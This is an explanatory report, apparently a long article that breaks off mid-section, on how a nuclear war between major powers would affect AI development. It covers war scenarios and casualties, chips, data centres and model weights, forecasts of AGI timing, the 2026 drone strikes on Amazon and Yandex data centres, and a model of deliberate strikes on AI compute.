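# AI development after a nuclear war between major powers

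## What a nuclear exchange destroys and what AI development needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) development has become a heavy industry. Companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings that hold many thousands of specialised processors. A small number of factories make those processors, and both the factories and the data centres need a large and steady supply of electricity. A nuclear war between major powers could wreck much of this industry in a day. Very few researchers have tried to answer directly whether that would stop AI progress for decades or only for some years, and which countries could resume the work.

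It is not obvious how a nuclear war between major powers would affect AI development. The industry's buildings and machines are concentrated in a few places, and many are in countries that would probably fight in such a war. But research papers, code and finished models are files, and a copy in Brazil is as good as the original in California. A surviving country could conceivably have capable AI running within weeks, even if nobody anywhere could make another advanced chip for a generation.

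### Four sizes of war

A strategic exchange is a nuclear war in which major powers strike each other's homelands with long-range weapons. The natural starting point for its possible scale is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that the US Congress called for and a committee of scientists and engineers finished in June 2025. The committee set out four scenarios for climate modellers to use, but did not assign them probabilities or calculate their consequences.

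| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to urban areas | Total yield | Yield in or next to urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large strategic exchange (US and Russia) | 2,000 | 400 | 815 Mt | 88 Mt |
| Moderate strategic exchange (US and China) | 400 | 180 | 154 Mt | 84 Mt |
| Regional exchange (India and Pakistan) | 150 | 20 | 3 Mt | 0.4 Mt |
| Single warhead, to "demonstrate resolve" | 1 | 0 | 0.02 Mt | 0 |

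The yields are sums of the committee's figures for each class of warhead. A megaton (Mt) is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT. An urban area here means a population centre of more than 100,000 people.

The table lists the countries whose arsenals the committee used to set the number of warheads in each case. For a war between the United States and Russia, it took half of the long-range warheads the two countries could deploy under their last arms treaty, which allowed 1,550 each, and added 500 shorter-range weapons for a regional war that comes first. The 400-warhead case assumes that China uses about half of its estimated arsenal and the United States responds with the same number. The 150-warhead case uses about half of India and Pakistan's combined arsenals.

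Some earlier studies assumed that each side would fire everything it had, but the National Academies judged that about half was more likely. Some warheads are always in reserve, some missiles and aircraft are in maintenance, and military planners expect a nuclear war to escalate in steps, with a chance at each step that one side stops. Even so, the committee warned that the true number in any of these wars could be more than double its estimate or less than half of it.

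Arsenals have also changed since then. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that counts the world's nuclear weapons each year, puts the total in January 2026 at 12,187 warheads, of which 4,012 were on missiles or with aircraft. New START, the treaty that set the 1,550 limit, expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects both Russian and American deployments to rise. China now has around 620 warheads, more than the 500 the committee assumed, so the 400-warhead scenario is probably already low.

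The targets of a nuclear exchange may matter more than the number of warheads. Strategists distinguish counterforce strikes, which aim at the enemy's weapons, bases and command posts, from countervalue strikes, which aim at cities and industry. Rodriguez (2019) argued in *How many people would be killed as a direct result of a US-Russia nuclear exchange?* that the United States and Russia have both shifted towards counterforce as their missiles became more accurate, and that neither would be likely to start a war by striking cities. Attacks on cities would become more likely as the war went on. On Rodriguez's reading, China's smaller arsenal is suited to threatening an enemy's largest cities but would do poorly against its missiles.

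Many missile silos are far from anything AI depends on, whereas laboratories and engineers cluster in and around cities. As the last column of the table shows, the US–China war puts nearly as much explosive energy on urban areas as the US–Russia war, with a fifth as many warheads. Explosive energy somewhat overstates the damage from large warheads, because the radius of heavy blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield, and the area therefore with its two-thirds power. Measured by area, the urban damage in the US–China war is about three quarters of that in the US–Russia war. That is still a lot for a war labelled "moderate", and it would fall on the two countries that lead in AI.

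Any estimate of how closely leaders would follow such a plan is a guess. *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, a column in The Cipher Brief, relays a remark that US military war games usually end once nuclear escalation begins, because nobody is prepared to say where it leads.

### Deaths and damage

A well-known estimate of immediate casualties comes from *Plan A*, a simulation by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security of a war between Russia and NATO that escalates from a single warning shot to attacks on cities. In the simulation, more than 90 million people are killed or injured within hours. Insider's *A terrifying new animation shows how 1 tactical nuclear weapon could trigger a US-Russia war* breaks this down into 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured. Strikes on each side's nuclear forces cause 3.4 million of these casualties, and strikes on cities cause 85.3 million.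 Alexander Glaser, one of the simulation's developers, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it is neither a forecast nor the most likely course of a war. According to the same article, the city strikes in the scenario are meant to hold back the enemy's recovery. An attacker with that aim would have good reason to target an advanced computing industry.

Rodriguez estimated a higher toll of 51 million direct deaths, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 75 million. The estimate comes from a model that combines expert surveys, forecasts and earlier studies into ranges for how many military sites and cities each side would hit. In this model, a first strike by the United States on Russian forces alone kills between 4.9 and 14 million people, well above the Plan A figure for strikes by both sides on each other's weapons. Much of the gap is probably due to fallout, which Plan A leaves out.

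Fifty-one million people is a little under 5 percent of the roughly 1.1 billion who live in Russia and the NATO countries, so most people in the countries struck would survive the explosions themselves. But the survivors would not be a representative sample of the population, because the deaths would be concentrated in large cities, where AI researchers are also concentrated.

According to the National Academies, about half of a nuclear warhead's energy goes into the shock wave, which knocks buildings down, and about 35 percent into heat, which can start fires many kilometres away. Fallout is radioactive dust, heaviest after explosions at or near the ground, and much of it comes down within 24 hours. Fallout hardly harms machines, but it can keep people away from them, so a data centre might be intact with nobody able to go in and run it. An explosion high above the atmosphere sends out an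 electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide region, but it causes no blast or fire on the ground. Soot from burning cities could darken and cool the planet for years.

The war would also end trade. The National Academies committee warned that a local shock could cascade through supply chains, financial systems and communication networks. This disruption and the soot would spread the war's effects to bystander states, the countries that no warhead hits. A bystander might keep every building it has but lose its supply of chips, spare parts and fuel in the same week.

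### What AI development needs

AI development needs chips, data centres, electricity, researchers, money, and the files that hold the models and the code. Some of these would survive a nuclear war much better than others.

AI chips, of which Nvidia's are the best known, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Compute, the field's term for computing power, is measured by the number of these chips or by the arithmetic operations they can perform. A country can use the chips it already has until they fail, but getting more requires a chip factory, or fab, and most of the fabs that can make the best chips are in Taiwan. Data centres, which need cooling, networking and a strong power connection, are easier to build than fabs. A country with a working construction industry can put one up if it can get the equipment to go inside. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as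 a city, and after a war they would compete for it with hospitals, water pumps and refrigeration.

A trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Companies publish some models as open-weight, meaning anyone may download them. Even the larger ones fit on a portable drive. Copies already exist on every inhabited continent, and probably no war could destroy them all. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are mostly trade secrets. Their weights are technically just as easy to copy, but only a few machines hold them. A bystander state would get one only if the company had stored a copy there and someone there could unlock it. The same is true of the companies' training code and unpublished methods.

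Researchers cannot be copied, and educating replacements takes many years. They are more widely spread than fabs, and they can move, as scientists have done after earlier wars. Part of what they know has never been written down, such as how to rescue a large training run that starts to go wrong, or why a fab's output suddenly drops. A country that lost its researchers would have to relearn this slowly, even if it still had all the published papers.

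AI development also needs money, which is easy to overlook because the industry has had so much of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. That revenue pays for more compute, which is used to build better models that bring in more revenue. A war would break this loop at once, because the customers are mostly businesses in rich countries, many of which would be at war. A government that wanted to continue development would have to fund it from a budget with more urgent demands.

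### Running, training and chipmaking

Some inputs to AI development would survive a nuclear war much better than others, so "resuming AI" could mean any of three separate achievements, and an answer that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

Running an existing model requires the fewest resources. It takes the weights, some chips, power and a few competent technicians. A single server with eight good chips can run a large open-weight model, though only for a modest number of users at a time.

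Training a new model is far harder than running an existing one, at least near the frontier. It requires thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, reliable power, and researchers who know how to design the run and keep it going. Smaller models need much less, so a country with a few hundred chips could still train something. It would be repeating what others did years earlier, although better methods might narrow the gap.

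A chip fab depends on machines, ultrapure chemicals and spare parts from many countries, and on engineers with years of practice. A country without a fab can still run and train models on the chips it has, though it may not be able to train a competitive one. Without new chips, computing power shrinks as old chips fail, and AI progress has to come from using the remaining hardware better.

### AI at the end of 2026

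How much a surviving country could do with a copied model depends on how good the models are when the war starts, and by December 2026 they are very good. The strongest work as agents that write and test software and complete long tasks with little supervision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

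The best evidence on how much AI research AI already does comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many tests into one score. For models from all developers together, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence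 that METR found most informative.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that Anthropic's pace has risen by 0.9 times its old rate, and that METR credits AI with 80 percent of that increase, or about 0.7. Without that part, Anthropic would still be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. So people, money and hardware apparently still account for more than half of the progress, even at a company that uses AI as heavily as any.

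That share may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the review's central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

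But METR was looking at a company with an enormous supply of chips in peacetime. After a nuclear exchange, a strong model could do the work of some of the researchers a country lacked, which no model could have done a few years ago. It would need working chips to run, and each experiment it proposed would need more.

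## A 2023 forecast of nuclear war delaying advanced AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made one of the few numerical estimates of the risk that nuclear war delays advanced AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they estimated a 7 percent chance that a nuclear war between great powers would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI) past 2043. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, though forecasters define it in different ways. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the paper in a forecasting contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which invited essays on topics including the likelihood of AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had won prizes in several forecasting competitions.

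The contest asked about AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly the cost of human labour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such AI, including robots, had to be in wide use by 2043, and they called it transformative AGI. They listed ten conditions that all had to be met, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding an economic depression. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied these to get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. One of the ten conditions was avoiding derailment by war, including nuclear war.

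### Ten percent times seventy percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also calculated the 7 percent by multiplying two probabilities. They put the chance of a great-power nuclear war by 2043 at 10 percent, and the chance that such a war would be severe enough to delay transformative AGI beyond 2043 at 70 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are not experts in war, so they based their 10 percent estimate on other people's forecasts. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 45 percent chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 23 percent chance of a third world war by 2050. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, about 30 subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) gave a median chance of 2 percent for a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trusted the tournament more, partly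 because Metaculus users had no money at stake, but they treated 2 percent as a lower bound and chose a number between the two sets of forecasts.

The two ends of that range describe different events. Great powers can fight without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war could ruin the AI industry without killing a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people). A US–Russia war with the 51 million direct deaths that Rodriguez estimated would count towards the 2 percent only if famine or social collapse killed many more people afterwards. Ten percent in twenty years is about half a percent a year, which seems a fair guess.

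The forecast gave a 40 percent chance of a severe war of any kind by 2042, and a roughly 75 percent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Together, these give a 30 percent chance that war causes a delay. Most of that risk comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan rather than from nuclear war.

In the essay, a great-power nuclear war has a 70 percent chance of causing the delay and a severe war in general has about 75 percent, which is odd because many severe wars would involve no nuclear weapons. Perhaps the nuclear category includes very small exchanges, while "severe" rules out small conventional wars. Neither number comes from a model of damage and repair, and either could change by ten or twenty points without contradicting anything else in the essay.

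### How war would slow AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support the 70 percent with a list of ways war could delay AGI. War can destroy data centres, power plants and fabs, as well as the factories that supply the fabs, some of which are the only ones of their kind. It can also stop the shipping that chipmaking relies on. Governments may draft engineers or divert chips from AGI research to the war effort. Demand for chips may collapse, along with investment in new factories, and investors may pull out at the mere threat of war. Many leading researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that losing thousands of them could set AI back by years.

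Most of the items on this list concern making chips or paying for them, and few would stop somebody from running an existing model. That omission made sense in 2023, because the AI in question did not exist yet and the forecast gave only a 46 percent chance that chip production and power supply would grow enough to support it. It matters more in 2026, when there are capable models to run.

### A missed deadline

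Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI by 2043 very unlikely, but reasoned that if it did come by then, it would more likely than not come in the last five years of the period. A delay of a few years would therefore often push it past 2043. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2040, for example, a delay of a little over three years would be enough, and replacing a single fab can take that long.

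So the 70 percent gives very little information about how long the delay would be, because a war that delays AI by four years counts the same as one that delays it by sixty.

Their figures for 2100 are more informative on this point. They raise the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70 to 90 percent, noting that a war could halt AGI development for decades and still leave time for AGI before 2100. If severe wars continued at the rate they assume up to 2042, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be around 85 percent. Some of those wars would come after AGI and so could not derail it. Even so, a 10 percent chance of derailment implies that they expect most severe wars to delay AGI rather than prevent it this century. Their estimate covers all kinds of war, with no separate figure for nuclear war.

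Once a nuclear war has happened, the forecast's 10 percent chance of one no longer matters, and only its 70 percent chance of a delay applies. That delay might be only a few years. The 70 percent seems too low for the National Academies' 2,000-warhead war and is surely too high for a war that stops after a single warhead.

### If AGI is close

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years may want to cut the paper's estimates substantially. Many forecasters now expect it that soon, although they disagree a great deal.

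The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the latest dates. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

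The panel answered in April and May 2026, and its forecast of near-term progress already looked too slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, under a definition with four conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

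The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose views have moved quickly this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two members' median dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

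In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed the work down.

These milestones are easier than transformative AGI, which also required cheap robots and wide use, but they still change the odds of a war coming first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 10 percent implies a half percent yearly risk of a great-power nuclear war. At that rate, the chances from December 2026 are as follows.

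| AGI would otherwise arrive | Forecast closest to this date | Chance that nuclear war comes first | Multiplied by 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| End of 2033 | Metaculus median | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| End of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median | 12% | 8% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war to become more likely as AGI approaches, because a rival government would see a threat to its exports and military power and have little time to react. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could weaken deterrence by making it easier to find the submarines and missiles that a country relies on for retaliation. It also argues that AI could influence military decisions in ways that make major wars more likely, possibly including nuclear strikes on cities, and that a race would leave governments less time to negotiate. Allyn-Feuer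 and Sanders raised their estimate for all wars for such reasons, but apparently not their 10 percent estimate for nuclear war. Yet if AGI is a year away, even five times the usual yearly risk gives less than a 3 percent chance that nuclear war comes first.

The 70 percent would also have to mean something different if AGI were due early. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a war would have to delay it by fifteen years to push it past 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give no probability for a delay that long.

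There would also be less work left to do. If survivors worked at a tenth of the pre-war pace, one remaining year of research would take them ten years, and twenty remaining years would take two hundred. The second figure is not a prediction, because they would speed up as they rebuilt, but the delay would still depend heavily on how much work was left when the war began. This reasoning fails if the last step needs more chips than the survivors have. They might then be a year from AGI at the pre-war pace but unable to reach it until somebody could make chips again.

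### Forecasts that assume no catastrophe

Many AGI forecasts leave out events like nuclear war, and it is not always clear how. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it had been unclear about this, and decided that from then on it would forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The update gives government intervention as an example of what this leaves out, and nuclear war would presumably be left out too.

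The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant explained in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* why the exact assumption matters. People often ask when AGI will arrive, given that no catastrophe happens first. They usually mean to set aside the possibility of a catastrophe, but the literal question is different, and its answer is an earlier date.

In Garrabrant's example, a forecaster called Alice thinks that whichever comes first, AGI or a nuclear war bad enough to end all AI work, will prevent the other. If there were no risk of war, she would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, which gives an average of year 50. She is also certain that, without AGI, the war would happen within the same century, with every date again equally likely.

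If Alice learns that AGI comes first, early AGI dates become more likely, because AGI in year 10 would come before 90 percent of the possible war dates, while AGI in year 90 would come before only 10 percent. For AGI in year *t*, the share of war dates still to come is 1 − *t*/100. Weighting every AGI date by that share, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives a density of (2/100)(1 − *t*/100), with a mean of 100/3, or about year 33. The median is about year 29, because the chance that AGI has arrived by year *m* is 1 − (1 − *m*/100)², which reaches one half at about 29. Garrabrant calls year 33 the median, but this mistake does not affect the argument.

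The average in this example falls by 17 years only because Alice has excluded every future in which the war came first, not because AI research has become faster. A commenter under the post pointed out an absurd consequence, using a forecast of the first human landing on another planet that some disaster might delay. The worse the disaster, the later the forecast, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The forecast then jumps to an earlier date, because futures with the disaster are excluded. A nuclear war that set AI back by thirty years could count as a catastrophe or not, depending on who was asking.

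Garrabrant proposes replacing the futures that end in war instead of discarding them. If a war comes in year 40, Alice picks another future in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by year 40, and she repeats this until she reaches one that ends in AGI. This restores her original average of year 50.

The median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts needs a similar correction, because it assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, which they consider 80 percent likely. Including the other 20 percent moves the date by which they give AGI a 50 percent chance to around 2057, based on interpolation between their published figures.

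Alice's numbers also show how much Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate depends on AGI arriving late. She puts the chance of war in the first 20 years at 20 percent, but the threat of war lowers her chance of AGI in that period only from 20 to 18 percent, a relative loss of 10 percent. AGI could arrive at any point in the 20 years, so on average war has only half that time to come first. If AGI could arrive only in the last five years, the loss would be 17.5 percent.

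Another commenter objected to Alice's treating the two dates as independent. Military conflict makes nuclear war more likely, but it can also speed up progress in computing. The early American computer ENIAC, for instance, calculated artillery tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over delay and acceleration

On forums about AI risk, people have argued over whether a nuclear war would delay AI at all, mostly in a few sentences each. In a discussion of whether anything could stop AI if AGI were near, one view was that a nuclear war would delay it, but only by decades. A sceptic about treaties replied that the major powers have not given up weapons they still find useful, and that AI is harder to ban than nuclear weapons because it takes a cloud-computing account rather than uranium and centrifuges. On this view, only damage severe enough to halt technological progress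 in general would slow AI down. However, cloud computing depends on data centres, which a war could destroy.

Another person replied that most nuclear wars would not slow AI much. If the superpowers struck each other but many developed countries survived, those countries could keep developing AI, and might even speed up because they would see it as a new means of protection. They thought only a war that deliberately targeted the AI industry and the world economy would stop AI development.

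ENIAC offers some support for the idea that war speeds up computing. But the United States built it with its own industry intact, and the countries that lead in AI would not have intact industry after a strategic nuclear exchange. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count military demand as a cause of delay, because the armed forces would take chips that researchers needed. A government that had few chips and was still at war would probably use them to run its existing models and put off training better ones.

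The third position is general collapse. Its supporters expect electromagnetic pulses to destroy most electronics, one nuclear war to lead to another, and a few billion people to die, after which nobody would be doing AI research. One supporter thought this too obvious to need an argument, but it needs one because the explosions alone would not kill billions. Deaths on that scale would have to come from famine and the loss of electricity, and their severity depends on the war.

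In a milder version of the pessimistic case, no one uses nuclear weapons. If a war ended trade between the United States and China, the economic crisis alone could hold back AI in both countries.

People disagree partly because they are imagining different wars. The optimist about AI assumes that many developed countries survive, and in several plausible wars they would. But few of those countries could replace their chips as they wore out. The person who started the discussion about stopping AI had suggested that progress could continue as long as one research group had enough hardware to scale up existing methods. Whether any group would have enough depends on how close advanced AI already was and how much hardware was left, which depends first on what happened to the data centres.

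## Attacks on data centres: the strikes of 2026 and a model of larger ones

Wartime attacks on data centres were rare until 2026, when they became common enough to show how computing services recover. In an earlier case, Russia hit Ukrainian government data centres with cruise missiles at the start of its invasion in 2022. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, an observatory that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks up to 17 October 2026.

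In the two best-known cases, drones hit three data centres belonging to one company. Most of the surrounding infrastructure still worked, the engineers were alive, and the company had other data centres it could use. A company in a country at nuclear war might have none of these advantages, so the recoveries of 2026 are probably close to a best case.

### Amazon in the Gulf and Yandex in Russia

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Even a fairly small explosion can therefore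 ruin equipment it doesn't hit directly.

Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not restore the resources and data that had existed only at two of the sites. Most customers had been able to resume work in other AWS regions, from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. For those with copies elsewhere, the outage lasted roughly as long as the move. AWS has committed to replacing the damaged equipment.

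Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked the data centres of Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and many of its everyday online services. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports disruption to ride-hailing, car-sharing, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming, and to government agencies that relied on Yandex's infrastructure.

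On 11 October, the day of the last strike, Yandex was already restoring search, maps, taxis and email, but it could not say when users would be able to access the money in its payment service, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Yandex took about three weeks to restore the key functions of all its services, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reports.

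Recovering the data took longer. Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), dated 10 November. The other 2.84 percent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing. By early December, 99.99 percent of the files on Yandex's consumer storage service were accessible again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). All these figures come from Yandex, which had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, but its admission of permanent loss makes them more believable.

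Yandex has since opened new cloud zones at undisclosed locations and made backups the default, according to *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (Tom's Hardware).

The AI hardware will be harder to replace. Yandex's three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine struck, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing their Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 design, because it has poor access to advanced chips. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports damage to machines that each perform about 20 million billion operations per second. A machine of that size needs somewhat more than a thousand A100s, so the three probably have a few thousand in total. Russia can't easily buy that many, although they make up only around 0.01% of the world's AI compute.

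Both companies recovered whatever had a copy outside the damaged buildings, and they had other machines to run it on. Model weights are easier to back up than the data of thousands of cloud customers, but a nuclear war could also destroy the other machines needed to run them.

### Where the world's AI chips are

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10 percent has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and other countries have the remaining 18 percent or so.

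China's share is the least certain, because many of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Measuring by electrical power instead of computing power makes little difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates China's share of power at about 11 percent and projects that by 2031 China will have 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent.

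Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The 18 percent outside the United States and China is about three million, as much as the whole world had about a year and a half earlier. Even if a war between the two countries destroyed every AI chip in both, the rest of the world would still have more AI compute than existed worldwide when companies trained the first widely used chatbots. However, it would be spread over many countries, some of which might also be in the war.

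Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies have data centres in many countries, so much of the AI hardware in a bystander state might belong to a company whose headquarters no longer existed. The state's government could seize the machines, but to run them it would need technicians who knew the systems and people who still had the access keys.

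The world has more than 12,000 data centres, according to CEOBS, but most of them do ordinary computing, and a small number of very large sites hold a growing share of the AI chips. The largest AI data centre is in the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that a big new Huawei site in China has 7 percent as much computing capacity. A few dozen sites could plausibly hold most of a leading country's AI compute. This concentration makes AI hardware much easier to destroy than the internet, which engineers spread out partly so that it would survive damage.

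### A model of strikes on AI compute

The attacks on Amazon and Yandex hardly affected frontier AI. In 2026 a researcher modelled a much larger attack, in which the United States or China deliberately destroys the other's AI compute. The model was meant to test an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction. Under this idea, each country would threaten to sabotage a rival that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The threat is worth making only if the sabotage would delay the rival for a long time.

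*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an analysis of how an AI race could lead to war, argues that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. It also points out that the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. An attack on data centres could therefore start a nuclear war, in which the AI industry would be a target from the first day.

The strike model begins with a target, the effective compute needed to train a certain kind of AI, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better method halves the operations needed for the same result, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

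The modeller took a published forecast of the world's compute and used Epoch AI's data to divide it among countries and sites. China's share falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the modeller assumed that imports, smuggling and remote access would become harder. For software, the modeller used the AI Futures Project's model, in which researchers with more compute for experiments find better methods sooner. Removing some of the hardware produces a second timeline, and the delay is how much later it reaches the target.

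In the minimal scenario, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the supply chain that makes the chips. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute has very little effect, because each year's deliveries are larger than the last and soon make up for the loss. Destroying chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, since most of the chips the country would have used do not exist yet. This attack has to happen early to cause a long delay, because a country close to superintelligence has already installed most of the chips it needs.

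The medium scenario combines the two kinds of attack. This adds little to the longest delay, but the attack stays effective until a later date, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the defender's compute at the start and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month. With chip production also damaged, the defender gets few new chips and loses most of them soon after installing them. This causes a much longer delay than a single attack. Ukraine did something similar on a tiny scale in the week after the Yandex strikes, when it hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

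The modeller puts the delays at roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The modeller has also estimated a delay of about 7.5 years, outside the usual range, for an early attack that hits the supply chain and cuts the leading company's present and future compute by 90 percent. The same attack causes a delay of only six months if it comes just before the training would have finished.

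The delays are this short partly because AI speeds up its own development in the model. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun, but the effect would have to grow much stronger to match the model. Otherwise, a country that had lost its chips would catch up more slowly.

### How a country regains lost compute

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that a country could lose 90 percent of its compute and hardly fall behind. Suppose the country's compute triples every year, a little slower than the recent world average. If its stock is 1 on the day of the attack, the planned stock after *t* years is 3^*t*. The attack destroys 0.9, but every chip on order still arrives on time and goes into a new building that was already planned. The actual stock after *t* years is then 3^*t* − 0.9.

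On the first day the country has 0.1 of its old stock of chips. It had that amount about 2.1 years earlier, because a stock that triples every year takes log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years to grow tenfold. Twelve months after the attack it has 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 instead of the planned 3. It would have reached 2.1 after about 0.68 years without the attack, so it is about 0.3 years behind. After two years the lag is about five weeks. The country gets back to its old stock when 3^*t* = 1.9, which takes about seven months. New chips alone account for this recovery, without any repairs.

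Because of the shortage, the chips available over the first twelve months still allow about half the planned computing. The country runs fewer experiments, finds some software improvements later, and may have to postpone a large training run. In the second year it loses only about a sixth of its planned computing.

All of this depends on the deliveries. If they stop on the day of the attack, the stock stays at 0.1, and the country starts 2.1 years behind its plan and falls another year behind every year. The table compares this with some intermediate cases. It sets the pre-war stock at 100 and assumes that no chips fail.

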